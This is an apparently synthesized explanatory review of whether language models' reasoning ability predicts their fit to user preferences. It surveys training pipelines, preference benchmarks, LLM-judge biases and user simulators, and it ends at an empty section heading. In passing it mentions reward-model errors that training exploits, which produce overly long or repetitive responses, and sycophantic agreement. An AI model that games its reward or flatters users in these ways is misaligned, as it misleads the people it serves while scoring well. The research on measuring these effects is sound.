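# Does reasoning ability predict preference alignment in language models?

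## What do reasoning ability and preference alignment mean, and how is each trained?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers grade assistants built from these models on whether their answers are correct and whether those answers suit the person who asked. Many models do well on both, but some solve hard mathematics and still give users answers they don't want, and researchers disagree about why.

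Two models can give a frightened patient the same correct diagnosis in different ways. One explains the mechanism in textbook vocabulary, while the other uses plain words, explains what usually happens next and acknowledges that the news is hard to hear. A test that checks only the diagnosis gives both models full marks, though only the plain answer is much use to her. A trainee doctor revising for an exam would find the textbook answer more useful. This example is based on *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models adapt to individual users. *PrefDisco* also shows that one person can want either answer, depending on the situation. Its example user, Alice, prefers precise terminology when she is studying and plain language when she is having a medical emergency.

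### What the two terms cover

General reasoning ability is what a model's scores on mathematics, code, science and logic tests have in common. The term is useful only because those scores tend to rise and fall together.

Preference alignment is how well a model's responses fit what users want, beyond being correct. Li and colleagues score this for one user and one request. They list the attributes that matter for the request, such as empathy or the amount of jargon, and give each a weight *w*, with the weights adding up to 1. A grader then gives the response a grade *g* of up to 5 on each attribute, and the score is the weighted sum *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … If the patient puts 0.8 of the weight on empathy and 0.2 on plain wording, an answer with grades of 5 and 4 scores 4.8, and a textbook answer with grades of 1 and 2 scores 1.2. Correctness is a separate yes-or-no condition, so a kind answer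 with the wrong diagnosis still fails.

Most research on preference alignment measures aggregate preference, meaning what most raters prefer, rather than what an individual user prefers. Researchers estimate it from votes or from a model trained on votes. The two kinds of preference can conflict. If 70 out of 100 raters like long answers, a model tuned to the votes will give long answers to the other 30 as well. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) warn in their statistical survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that combining everyone's preferences into a single reward can systematically favor the majority.

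Preference following is the part of preference alignment that concerns one user's preferences. It includes two different skills, and a model could be good at the first and very bad at the second. The first is acting on a preference the user has stated, such as "no jargon, please." The second is needed when the user doesn't state a preference, either because she doesn't think of it or because she doesn't know what she needs. The model then has to recognize that information is missing and ask a useful question before it answers. Li and colleagues test the skills separately. In one condition the model receives the user's full profile at the start, and in the other it has up to five turns of conversation to discover the profile.

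Preference alignment is different from two other properties that are also often called "alignment". The first is refusing harmful requests. Someone who asks for a working phishing email wants one, so a refusal that a safety test rewards doesn't fit the user's preference. The second is imitating human behavior. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted a mathematical model of human politeness to the word choices of language models. In the human experiment behind that model, people who wanted to be both honest and kind about a one-star cake would call it "not amazing". A language model that picks the same phrase resembles people in that respect, but the baker may have wanted blunt feedback.

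### The training pipeline

Developers train a model in stages, and the stages aim at different things. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient case because its developers published the data and the intermediate models for every stage. The table follows its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think. (A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers.)

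| Stage | Data for Olmo 3 Think | What the training rewards | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, then a smaller selected mix | Predicting the next token | Neither ability directly |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | About 2.3 million example responses | Reproducing the example | Whatever the examples display |
| Preference optimization | 200,000 pairs of responses | Favoring the chosen response over the rejected one | Usually preference alignment; in this case reasoning |
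| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | About 105,000 prompts | Passing a check, or a high mark from a judge model | Mostly reasoning |

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, notes that a base model may respond to a quiz question with another quiz question, since that is what usually comes next in quizzes. Post-training is everything after pretraining that turns this predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Pretraining still matters for both abilities, because it supplies the knowledge and habits of expression that post-training builds on. The boundary between the two is not sharp. After its main pretraining run, the Olmo team trained its model on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and deliberately mixed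 in instructions and worked chains of thought.

In SFT the model learns to imitate example responses, so the choice of examples decides which ability benefits. About 72 percent of the examples for the smaller Think model in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) concerned mathematics, science or code, and about 4 percent came from two collections of ordinary chat, based on the paper's counts. Other language models wrote most of the responses, which is now common practice. A model can therefore pick up habits of writing from another developer's model without anyone having asked users about them.

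Preference optimization trains a language model on judgments of which response is better. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. They then train the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its SFT version. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. Developers have traditionally used preference optimization for preference alignment, though it is unclear whose preferences it captures. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists a narrow population of labelers among the weaknesses of RLHF.

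Preference judgments may not come from people. For Olmo 3 Think, the team took the chosen response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a far weaker 0.6-billion-parameter model, on the assumption that the larger model reasons better. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 250,000 pairs from two sources for the chat-oriented Olmo 3 model. Half were built by the same method, and GPT-4.1 chose the preferred response in the other half. Without examining the pairs, knowing that a model went through preference optimization therefore tells us little about how much it was trained to please users.

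RLVR rewards answers that a program can check. The model writes several answers to a problem, a checker gives each a 1 or a 0, and training makes the answers with above-average marks more likely. If three answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.375, so each correct answer gets a weight of +0.625 and each wrong one a weight of −0.375. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every weight is zero and the Olmo team drops the problem. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls RLVR the method of choice for eliciting reasoning, and reports that developers have since extended the approach to tasks where taste matters, with a model scoring each answer against a rubric. Olmo 3 Think's training already included some scoring by a model. Roughly a fifth of the prompts in its last stage were general chat, and an LLM judge (a language model used to score responses) marked the answers between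 0 and 1, which is not a verifiable reward in the strict sense.

### Why a check and a preference are different signals

A preference compares two responses, unlike a check, which judges a response on its own. The standard model of preference data, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, assigns every response a hidden reward *r* and sets the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B at σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Equal rewards give a 50 percent chance, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change these probabilities because the gaps stay the same, so we can't tell from the votes alone whether both responses were excellent or both were useless.

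The signals also fail in different ways. A check has little noise, but correct answers to hard problems may be so rare that the model seldom earns a reward. Preferences are noisy and vary between raters, and the reward model that approximates them has errors that training can exploit. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive and overly long responses that score well with the reward model but badly with people. They also point out that verifiable rewards do not directly encode helpfulness, tone or style. The medical checker, for example, approves a correct diagnosis however bluntly the response states it.

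Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, argue that rankings lose information even when the raters are perfect. In an example with illustrative numbers that fit the paper's construction, a model must use one style for three kinds of question. A direct style scores 1, 1 and 0 on them, a cautious style that double-checks itself scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, and an eccentric style scores 0, 0 and 1. The cautious style has the highest total, 2.3 against 2 and 1, but it never ranks first on any question. If each style gets two points for first place and one for second, the direct style beats it by 4 to 3. Standard RLHF in effect counts rankings this way. Their general theorem is a worst-case result about an idealized learner, and they note that a small amount of absolute scoring recovers most of what is lost, so the theorem should not be read as a forecast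 for any actual model.

They also ran a small experiment. For each of 50 questions, they took two correct answers, one that backtracked and one that went straight to the result, and asked a language model to choose between them as a human rater would. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Since RLVR tends to strengthen backtracking, this suggests that the two kinds of training can work against each other. I would not rely on this result too heavily, because no people took part and many current assistants keep the chain of thought separate from the final answer, so a rater may never see it.

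Preference votes also partly reflect correctness. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a collection of votes by 1,500 people from 75 countries. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named a former president, the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the rater chose the second answer. We can't tell from the vote whether the rater preferred that answer for its accuracy or its manner. Since correct answers win votes, any score based on votes will rise somewhat with reasoning ability, whether or not the model fits its users better.

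### Families, versions and checkpoints

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a name and usually some pretraining data, architecture or training methods. A version is one released member of the family, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Olmo 3 has two sizes, and each has a base version, a Think version and an Instruct version that answers without a long chain of thought. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that Think and Instruct share all training up to and including the SFT on chains of thought, and are trained separately after that. Any difference in preference alignment between the two must therefore come from the later training.

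Outsiders can rarely reason like that about commercial models. Many developers release a model's weights but withhold its data. Ettinger and colleagues complain that the leading open work on RLVR builds on models whose pretraining data outsiders cannot inspect. Developers of closed models usually keep the weights private as well, and they seldom say which examples they used, whose judgments they collected, or whether a new version uses the old base model or a new one, so two versions with the same family name may have less in common than you would expect from the name.

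### What "predicts" means

Suppose researchers score fifty models on reasoning and on preference alignment and plot one dot per model. The correlation *r* measures how closely the dots follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Rank correlation uses each model's rank instead of its score, so it measures only how well the two orders agree, and a single extreme model cannot distort it much.

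Squaring *r* gives the share of the variance in alignment scores that a straight-line prediction from reasoning scores explains. At *r* = 0.7 that share is 0.49, so about half the variance is unexplained. Even with a correlation this strong, the better reasoner of two randomly chosen models is also the better aligned only about three times in four, assuming the scores follow a joint normal distribution. Some of the unexplained variance is measurement noise rather than real difference between models. If two runs of the same alignment test correlate at only 0.8, no measure of reasoning can be expected to explain more than 80 percent of the variance in the alignment scores.

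Even if reasoning ability predicts preference alignment across models, training one model to reason better may not improve its alignment. A developer with more money can buy more computing power and hire more raters, so its models will tend to be good at both even if neither ability improves the other. Within a single model, the relation could be absent or negative. When the Olmo team extended the last stage of training for its larger Think model, the model's mathematics scores rose and its chat score fell. Measuring the effect of reasoning training requires a matched pair, meaning two models, or two settings of one model, that differ only in the factor under study.

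There are four possible explanations for how well a model aligns with users' preferences, and more than one may be partly true. The simplest is that general ability improves alignment, because working out what a person needs is itself a reasoning problem. The second is that alignment depends on alignment training, so a model that reasons very well will still serve users badly if its developers spent little effort on users' preferences. The third is that models in the same family have similar alignment because they share pretraining data or a developer's working habits. The fourth is that the gap between reasoning ability and alignment is partly a measurement error, because judges and voters reward or penalize models for things that users do not care about.

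## How is preference alignment scored, and what distorts the score?

To correlate reasoning with preference alignment, researchers need a score for each. Mathematics and coding tests supply the reasoning score, and most of them have an answer key. User preferences have no answer key, so researchers use votes, tests built around one stated preference, or the verdicts of another model. Errors in these scores can make a strong reasoner look badly aligned when its users are happy, or hide poor alignment.

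### Votes and ratings

Chatbot Arena, a website whose votes many researchers use, shows a visitor two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and records which one the visitor prefers. Analysts rank the models from these votes by applying the Bradley-Terry model from the previous section to language models instead of single responses. Each language model gets one hidden strength, and a program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely.

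Elo ratings, which come from chess, express the same idea in points. A model that leads by *D* points should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of comparisons. A 100-point lead can look decisive on a leaderboard, but it means winning about 64 percent of comparisons, so voters still prefer the other model more than a third of the time. A 10-point lead means winning about 51 percent. Ratings change after each vote, and they change more when the result is unexpected. With the common update constant of 32, a model with a 100-point lead gains 11.5 points for a win and loses 20.5 for a defeat.

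### A test of stated preferences

Ratings can't show whether a model takes account of what a particular user told it. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, built PrefEval to test this. In one example, a user says she doesn't like jazz and later asks for travel tips for New Orleans. The obvious generic answer would recommend jazz, so a model that ignores her preference should fail.

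PrefEval has 1,000 preference-question pairs on 20 everyday topics, and each preference comes in three forms, for 3,000 pairs in all. The user may state the preference in a sentence, reveal it by accepting or rejecting options, or mention it in passing during a conversation about something else. Up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated chat from real users separate the preference from the question. The score is pass or fail, unlike PrefDisco's weighted grades. An LLM judge checks whether the response breaks the preference and whether it is helpful, and two further checks identify the type of error. PrefEval also has a multiple-choice version that doesn't need a judge.

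These results describe models from 2024 or earlier, not current ones. With no extra prompting, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to below 30 percent when five turns of other conversation separated the stated preference from the question, and to below 10 percent for most models at ten turns. On restaurant questions at ten turns, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, passed 50 percent of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each passed 7 percent. A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences raised those scores to 98, 45 and 91 percent, respectively. Gemini evidently could find and apply the preference, but rarely did so without the reminder. At 300 turns with the reminder, o1-preview still scored 98 percent, but the other two scored 5 percent or less, and their failure there looks more like one of memory.

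PrefEval's score thus reflects both a model's ability to find a preference in a long conversation and its tendency to use it. The comparison favors the reasoning model, though it covers one topic, and o1-preview may have used more computation per answer. Adding more preferences to the conversation also made models more likely to respect the original one, even when the new ones conflicted with it. Zhao, Hong and colleagues suspect that the extra preferences draw the model's attention to preferences in general. If so, the score also depends on how often preferences come up in the conversation.

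### How accurate are the models that judge?

Many alignment scores come from LLM judges and reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these models can tell which of two good answers suits a particular person. Each of its 2,830 questions comes from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and another that avoided it. For meeting the user's needs, human raters gave the fitting answers average marks above 4.8 out of 5 and the others below 1.5. A judge or reward model scores a point when it prefers the fitting answer, so guessing would score about 50 percent.

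| Judge or reward model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion parameters | 48.5% | 59.0% | 55.8% |
| InternLM2, 7 billion | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 63.2% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1 billion | 62.1% | 70.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |

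No model scored above 76 percent in any domain, and larger models did not reliably score higher. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 scored lower than the 7-billion version in every domain, and a 1-billion-parameter reward model roughly matched GPT-5.1 in two of the three domains.

By default the models saw the question and the answers but nothing about the user, so they could only apply their general taste, and this result doesn't prove that reasoning is useless for judging personal fit. General taste could still help, because the unfitting answers were also slightly worse in general (4.3 to 4.7 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, against 4.9 to 5.0). Adding the user's raw history lowered accuracy. When Ma and colleagues had a separate model turn the history into a list of likely wants, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the baseline, and with the true list it was nearly perfect.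 The difficulty is therefore in working out what the person wants, and the default test gives even a strong reasoner no evidence for doing so. The team also argues that their scores predict how well a reward model will steer another model, but the rank correlations were only 0.26 and 0.37, across six reward models.

### Style and length

*Arena-Hard-Auto* is a cheaper substitute for human votes. An LLM judge compares a model's answers to 500 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model, and the model's score is its win rate. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked the judges for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Averaged over four judges, the style verdict correlated with the overall verdict at 0.999, correctness at 0.88, safety at 0.73 and conciseness at 0.11. These correlations can't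 show what determines the overall verdict, since a judge that favors an answer overall may also rate it higher on every criterion.

The team's other experiment is more convincing because it changed the answers themselves. Adding one significant factual error to each answer lowered the model's score by 13 percent, while compressing the answers lowered it by 63 percent and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96 percent. Real users might well hate sarcasm too, but few would mind a false statement less than a short answer. The judge was the small model GPT-4o mini, which may have missed some of the errors.

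To test whether judges' preferences track world knowledge, instruction following and safety, Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench from 19 existing tests, with 152,380 questions that have known answers. Safety here mainly means refusing harmful requests, which is different from preference alignment. The clearest evidence comes from comparing models before and after DPO, which raised the judge's scores substantially but mostly did not bring similar gains on the tests with known answers. For a small Llama model trained on the Magpie dataset, the judge's score on Arena-Hard rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while instruction following rose by 1.9 points, safety rose by 5.0 and world knowledge fell by 1.8. With two other starting datasets, the judge's score also rose and knowledge also fell, but safety hardly changed, and instruction following rose in one case and fell in the other.

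They claim in their abstract that judge preferences "do not correlate" with these concrete measures, which is stronger than their comparison of public leaderboards supports. Across eight leading models, human votes on Chatbot Arena correlated at 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. Arena-Hard correlated with them at 0.40 and 0.51. Eight models are too few to settle much, since an observed 0.65 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9. A weaker correlation for Arena-Hard is still plausible, because a developer can teach a small model an agreeable style without teaching it to reason. One fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters ranked above GPT-4. A bias toward style lowers the correlation between reasoning and measured alignment, but it would raise the correlation if the developers of the best reasoners also put the most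 work into style.

Length is the part of style that researchers have studied most. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that all five of the 2026 LLM judges it covers still favor longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most judges favored longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favored concise ones. If stronger reasoners write longer answers, a bias toward length raises their scores and increases the correlation between reasoning ability and preference alignment, and if they write shorter answers, it lowers the correlation.

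Analysts can control for length by estimating how a comparison would have gone if both answers had been equally long, and they can control for headings, lists and bold type in the same way. These controls can also remove real differences in alignment, because some users want detail and a model that gives it to them is better aligned. Reporting results both with and without the controls is more informative than reporting either alone.

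### Position and family

Some judges favor whichever answer they read first. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four older open-weight model families judge one another's answers in both orders, and swapping the order changed the winner in 55 percent of cases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports that this bias has almost disappeared from the judges of 2026, so it mainly affects older results. Like noise, it brings models' scores closer together and weakens any correlation. Judging each pair in both orders removes the systematic part of the bias, but pairs whose winner changes become ties, and any information in them is lost.

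The same experiment tested whether judges favor answers from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues held the answers fixed and changed the judge, because a Qwen judge might score Qwen's answers above the rest simply because they are better. Yi's answers won 49.7 percent of the available points from the Yi judge and 42.1 percent from the other three. All four families showed an advantage, from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, although no model judged its own output. Controlling for length, for quality and for human verdicts did not shrink the advantage. Familiarity seems to explain part of it, since judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect by 61 percent.

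The average advantage of 6.7 points for models from the judge's own family is enough to matter when scores are close. It is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbors in one top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that uses an LLM judge. However, *Judging the Judges* reports family preferences that varied between judges and did not consistently match the judge's own family. Where the bias exists, it raises the correlation between reasoning and measured alignment if models from the judge's family are the stronger reasoners, and lowers it if they are the weaker ones. It also makes the alignment scores of models from one family more similar, which could be mistaken for an effect of shared training.

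A panel of judges from several model families reduces this problem, especially if no judge scores models from its own family. It helps much less with biases that the judges share. In Feuer and colleagues' experiment, the link between style and the overall verdict was equally strong for all four judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports that when answers are rewritten with a different sentiment, some rewrites change almost every judge's verdict and others change almost none.

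### Averaging over users

A leaderboard also averages over people, and Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) conclude in *Personalized Benchmarking* that many users' preferences bear little resemblance to the consensus. They ranked models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users with at least 25 votes, then compared each ranking with the one from everyone's votes. With Elo ratings, the rank correlation averaged 0.43 and ranged from −0.32 to 0.90 across users. With Bradley-Terry ratings, it averaged 0.04 and was below 0.1 for 57 percent of users.

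Much of this gap may be noise. The average user had submitted 59 different prompts, and the data covers 20 models, so a typical user saw each model only about six times. With six votes, a model's win rate has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, while a 100-point Elo lead raises the expected win rate by only 14. Someone who agreed completely with the consensus could easily produce a personal ranking that looks unrelated to it. The two methods disagree despite using the same votes, which also suggests noise. Bradley-Terry estimates become unreliable when votes are sparse, and a model that has won all of its comparisons with a user has no finite strength estimate.

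Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted users' rankings from the topics and style of their prompts. Their error was lower than a uniform prediction's by 35 percent for Elo and 12 percent for Bradley-Terry. They chose the prediction model's design using the same 18 users they tested it on, so the real improvement is probably smaller. A good check would be to simulate users who all share the consensus taste, each with as many votes as a real user, and see how low the correlations fall.

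People surely differ in taste, but we can't tell from this study by how much. Averaging across people raises the correlation with reasoning, because their differences in taste partly cancel out while their shared preference for correct answers remains.

### Simulated users

Testing whether a model asks good questions requires someone to answer them, and researchers often use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks, mainly with GPT-5.2 as the assistant. The assistant succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with human customers. With most general-purpose simulators, it succeeded more often, in up to 77.8 percent of tasks.

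The simulated users were easier to serve than people. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its turns, compared with 15 percent for people, and almost never wrote a short message. A person might open by asking for help with a return, while a simulator tends to supply a full name, an email address and an order number, so an assistant can do well without ever asking for missing information. The score then depends mostly on solving the task, which masks a gap between reasoning and preference following and raises the correlation between them.

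Simulators also give generous ratings. GPT-5.1's ratings of the assistant's human-likeness were higher than the human customers' by 55 percent of the scale's range. If every model gets high ratings, their scores can differ less, and the correlation falls. Replacing the ratings with a program's check does not solve this. The human customers judged the task a success in 71 percent of the cases the program recorded as failures, and they disagreed at least partly with a third of the successes it recorded.

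Better instructions for the simulator may help. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between people and nine assistants, then gave a simulator profiles of the users' knowledge and writing habits. The rank correlation between simulated and human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. But they extracted each profile from that person's own conversation, so the simulator had information that nobody would have about a new user. When Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt based on their findings about human customers, the simulator's overall resemblance to people got worse. They recommend using simulators only for broad comparisons and having people repeat a sample of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking of models holds.

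### Small human checks, noise and ceilings

Human validation is the best remedy for most of these problems, but the samples are often small. Zhao, Hong and colleagues checked 200 of their judge's verdicts and found 5 percent wrong. That is reassuring for the average over ten models, but if the checks were spread evenly, each model got only 20, and even 20 correct verdicts out of 20 are compatible with a true error rate of 14 percent. If the judge mis-scored one model because of its style, the check could miss the error, and that model could look like an exception to the link between reasoning and alignment.

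People also disagree with each other. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the two annotators they kept agreed on 266 of 400 comparisons. Dou and colleagues found that when two people used the same assistant for the same writing topic, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point out of ten in 42 percent of cases. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences in taste, but all of it adds noise when each model gets a single score.

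Random noise pulls a correlation toward zero by a predictable amount. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √(*R*₁*R*₂), where each *R* is a test's reliability, meaning how well it correlates with a repeat of itself. If the true correlation is 0.8, the reasoning test is perfectly reliable, and the alignment test has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.57. Researchers can correct for this if they run the alignment test twice or collect more votes.

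Alignment scores near the top of the scale can also hide a link with reasoning ability, because they barely vary between models. On PrefEval's multiple-choice task, six models given a reminder scored between 94 and 98 percent when the preference had just come up. With 3,000 tokens in the conversation, scores with the same reminder ranged from 59 to 96 percent. The short version alone would make reasoning ability seem unrelated to following preferences. Scores near zero have the same effect, as in PrefEval's long conversations without a reminder.

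A few weak models can produce the opposite error by inflating the correlation. Participants in Dou and colleagues' study rated all nine assistants similarly on writing, except the two small Phi-3 models. If those two also reason worst, a correlation over all nine will look fairly strong even though reasoning doesn't predict ratings among the other seven. Recalculating without the weakest models, or using harder tasks that separate the others, would show whether this has happened.

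## How much of the difference in preference alignment does general ability explain?

Published estimates of how much of the difference in preference alignment general ability explains range from almost none to about three quarters. They depend on how researchers measure alignment and which models they compare, and the highest come from samples that mix very weak models with strong ones. In the study that addresses the question most directly, the estimates were 43 percent for one kind of work and 50 percent for another, with a wide margin of error.

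### Can one number summarize ability?

Researchers use principal component analysis to check how closely capability scores rise and fall together. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescale every column to the same average and spread. Then they find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component, and the larger the share of the table's variance it explains, the better a single number can summarize a model's scores. The share would be a little over 20 percent for five unrelated tests given to many models, and 100 percent for five tests whose scores were perfectly correlated.

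Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the method to 19 models and five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, code and science. The first component weighted the five tests almost equally and explained 90 percent of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 60 percent in human test batteries. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a similar pattern across 156 models and ten benchmarks with factor analysis, a related method that uses only the variance the tests share. One factor explained 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76.

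Part of this agreement comes from the choice of models. Later models tend to be better than early ones at everything, so, as Krakauer points out, a sample that spans several years will show high correlations between almost any two tests. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 percent of the variance for eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 percent for four models released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models had arrived. The drop might mean that models have begun to specialize, but four models are too few to establish that. With a sample that small, the first component must explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random, and it will usually explain much more.

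Model size may also contribute to any correlation between general ability and preference alignment. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is largely a proxy for parameter count. If so, the correlation may partly reflect developers' budgets.

Both sets of benchmarks consist mostly of capability tests, so they can't show whether preference alignment belongs to the general factor. Even a cognitive test can fall outside the factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave a smaller group of models a set of visual pattern puzzles, and the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks.

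### Adding human preference to the comparison

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely various safety and alignment tests followed general capability, because they worried that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They took the first principal component of 26 chat models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks, which explained 71 percent of the variance, and used each model's position on it as its capability score. These scores ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for the far larger Mixtral 8x22B. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between models' capability scores and their results on each alignment test.

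The general factor had a rank correlation of 0.62 with scores on Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, and 0.79 with scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions with an LLM judge. Training compute predicted the scores almost as well as the general factor did, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.80, which fits Kearns's suspicion that model size accounts for much of the general factor.

Ren and colleagues compared these figures with the average correlation between two typical capability benchmarks in their sample, which was 0.68. By that standard, MT-Bench is effectively another capability test, and Arena is close to being one. They concluded that alignment with human preferences, as these tests measure it, mostly reflects capability and training compute.

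That conclusion goes somewhat too far. The squared correlations are 39 percent for Arena ranks and 62 percent for MT-Bench ranks, which leaves much of the variance unexplained. With at most 26 models, the true Arena correlation could be from about 0.3 to 0.8. The sample included very weak models, such as the half-billion-parameter Qwen, which tend to inflate a correlation. All of the models are also now old.

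### What is left after ability

To study the unexplained part, researchers predict each model's alignment from its ability and look at the error, called the residual. Suppose five models have the scores below. The best-fitting straight line predicts an alignment score of 28 plus half the ability score.

| Invented model | Ability | Alignment | Predicted alignment | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
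| A | 40 | 50 | 48 | +2 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 53 | −3 |
| C | 60 | 65 | 58 | +7 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 63 | −13 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 68 | +7 |

The correlation between ability and alignment is 0.69, so ability explains 47 percent of the variance in alignment. Models A, B and D have the same alignment score, but only D scores far below what we would expect from its ability. C and E have the same residual (the difference between actual and expected alignment), although E is better aligned. A user choosing a model should therefore look at the alignment score. The residual is useful for studying what, besides ability, makes models differ.

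D's residual of −13 may arise because its developer put little effort into users' preferences, because the judge marks down D's style, or by chance. A shortfall of 13 means little if D's alignment score moves by ten points each time the test is repeated. A second shortfall on a test with different tasks would suggest a lasting trait of the model.

### Finding out what the user wants

In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) looked for a trait of this kind in 14 models. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical description of acting step by step when part of the situation is hidden.) They measured whether an assistant can discover which task a user has in mind. This is close to the second skill in preference following, which is recognizing that information is missing and asking for it.

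Each task is fully specified, but the specification is hidden from the assistant. In one task, the user wants a toy excavator with an electric universal wheel, for children aged three and over. A user simulator opens with "I need something to keep him busy." The assistant can ask questions for up to 15 turns and decides when it has enough information to start the task. The simulator answers briefly and doesn't volunteer details. Another language model, with access to the hidden task, updates the user's idea of what she wants as the conversation brings up relevant points.

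After every turn, the researchers ask the assistant, in a separate conversation, to rank 15 candidate tasks from most to least likely. One of them is the real task. The main score, CommitRank, depends on the position of the real task when the assistant stops asking:

CommitRank = 1 − (position − 1)/14

An assistant scores 1 if it ranks the right candidate first, 0.5 if it ranks it eighth and 0 if it ranks it last. Ranking the candidates at random would give an average score of 0.5 and put the right one first about 7 percent of the time.

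The tasks were shopping for a product, professional work from the GDPVal benchmark, and command-line coding from Terminal-Bench. With the vaguest opening requests, the average model put the right task first in 22 percent of shopping conversations, 28 percent of GDPVal conversations and 32 percent of Terminal-Bench conversations. When the opening request was concrete, the averages rose to 28, 88 and 78 percent. So the models could recognize most professional and coding tasks from a clear description, and had trouble mainly when they had to obtain that description themselves.

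#### Shopping

In shopping, all 14 models were almost equally capable, scoring between 81 and 88 percent when the researchers gave them the full specification. Dai and colleagues report that CommitRank nevertheless ranged from 0.28 to 0.81. The upper figure doesn't seem to apply to the vaguest requests, because the best shopping reward for those requests, calculated as 1.5 times CommitRank minus 0.02 for each turn, corresponds to a CommitRank of about 0.65. Even with 0.65 as the maximum, the range is wide. First-place accuracy ranged from 8 percent for GPT-5.4-nano to 54 percent for Qwen3.5-35B.

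The shopping setting, intended as a control for capability, holds shopping capability constant but not general ability, since the same models differed enormously on Terminal-Bench. General ability could in principle still explain the spread, but the individual results make this unlikely. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest first-place accuracy in both other settings, yet it put the right product first only 14 percent of the time.

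Scores at the low end of the scale also need some caution. Qwen3.5-9B put the right product first 16 percent of the time, more than twice the chance rate, but its average CommitRank was well below what random ranking would give. Misunderstanding users alone probably wouldn't produce both results. Some conversations may have gone wrong in a way that pushed the right product to the bottom of the list.

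#### The other two settings

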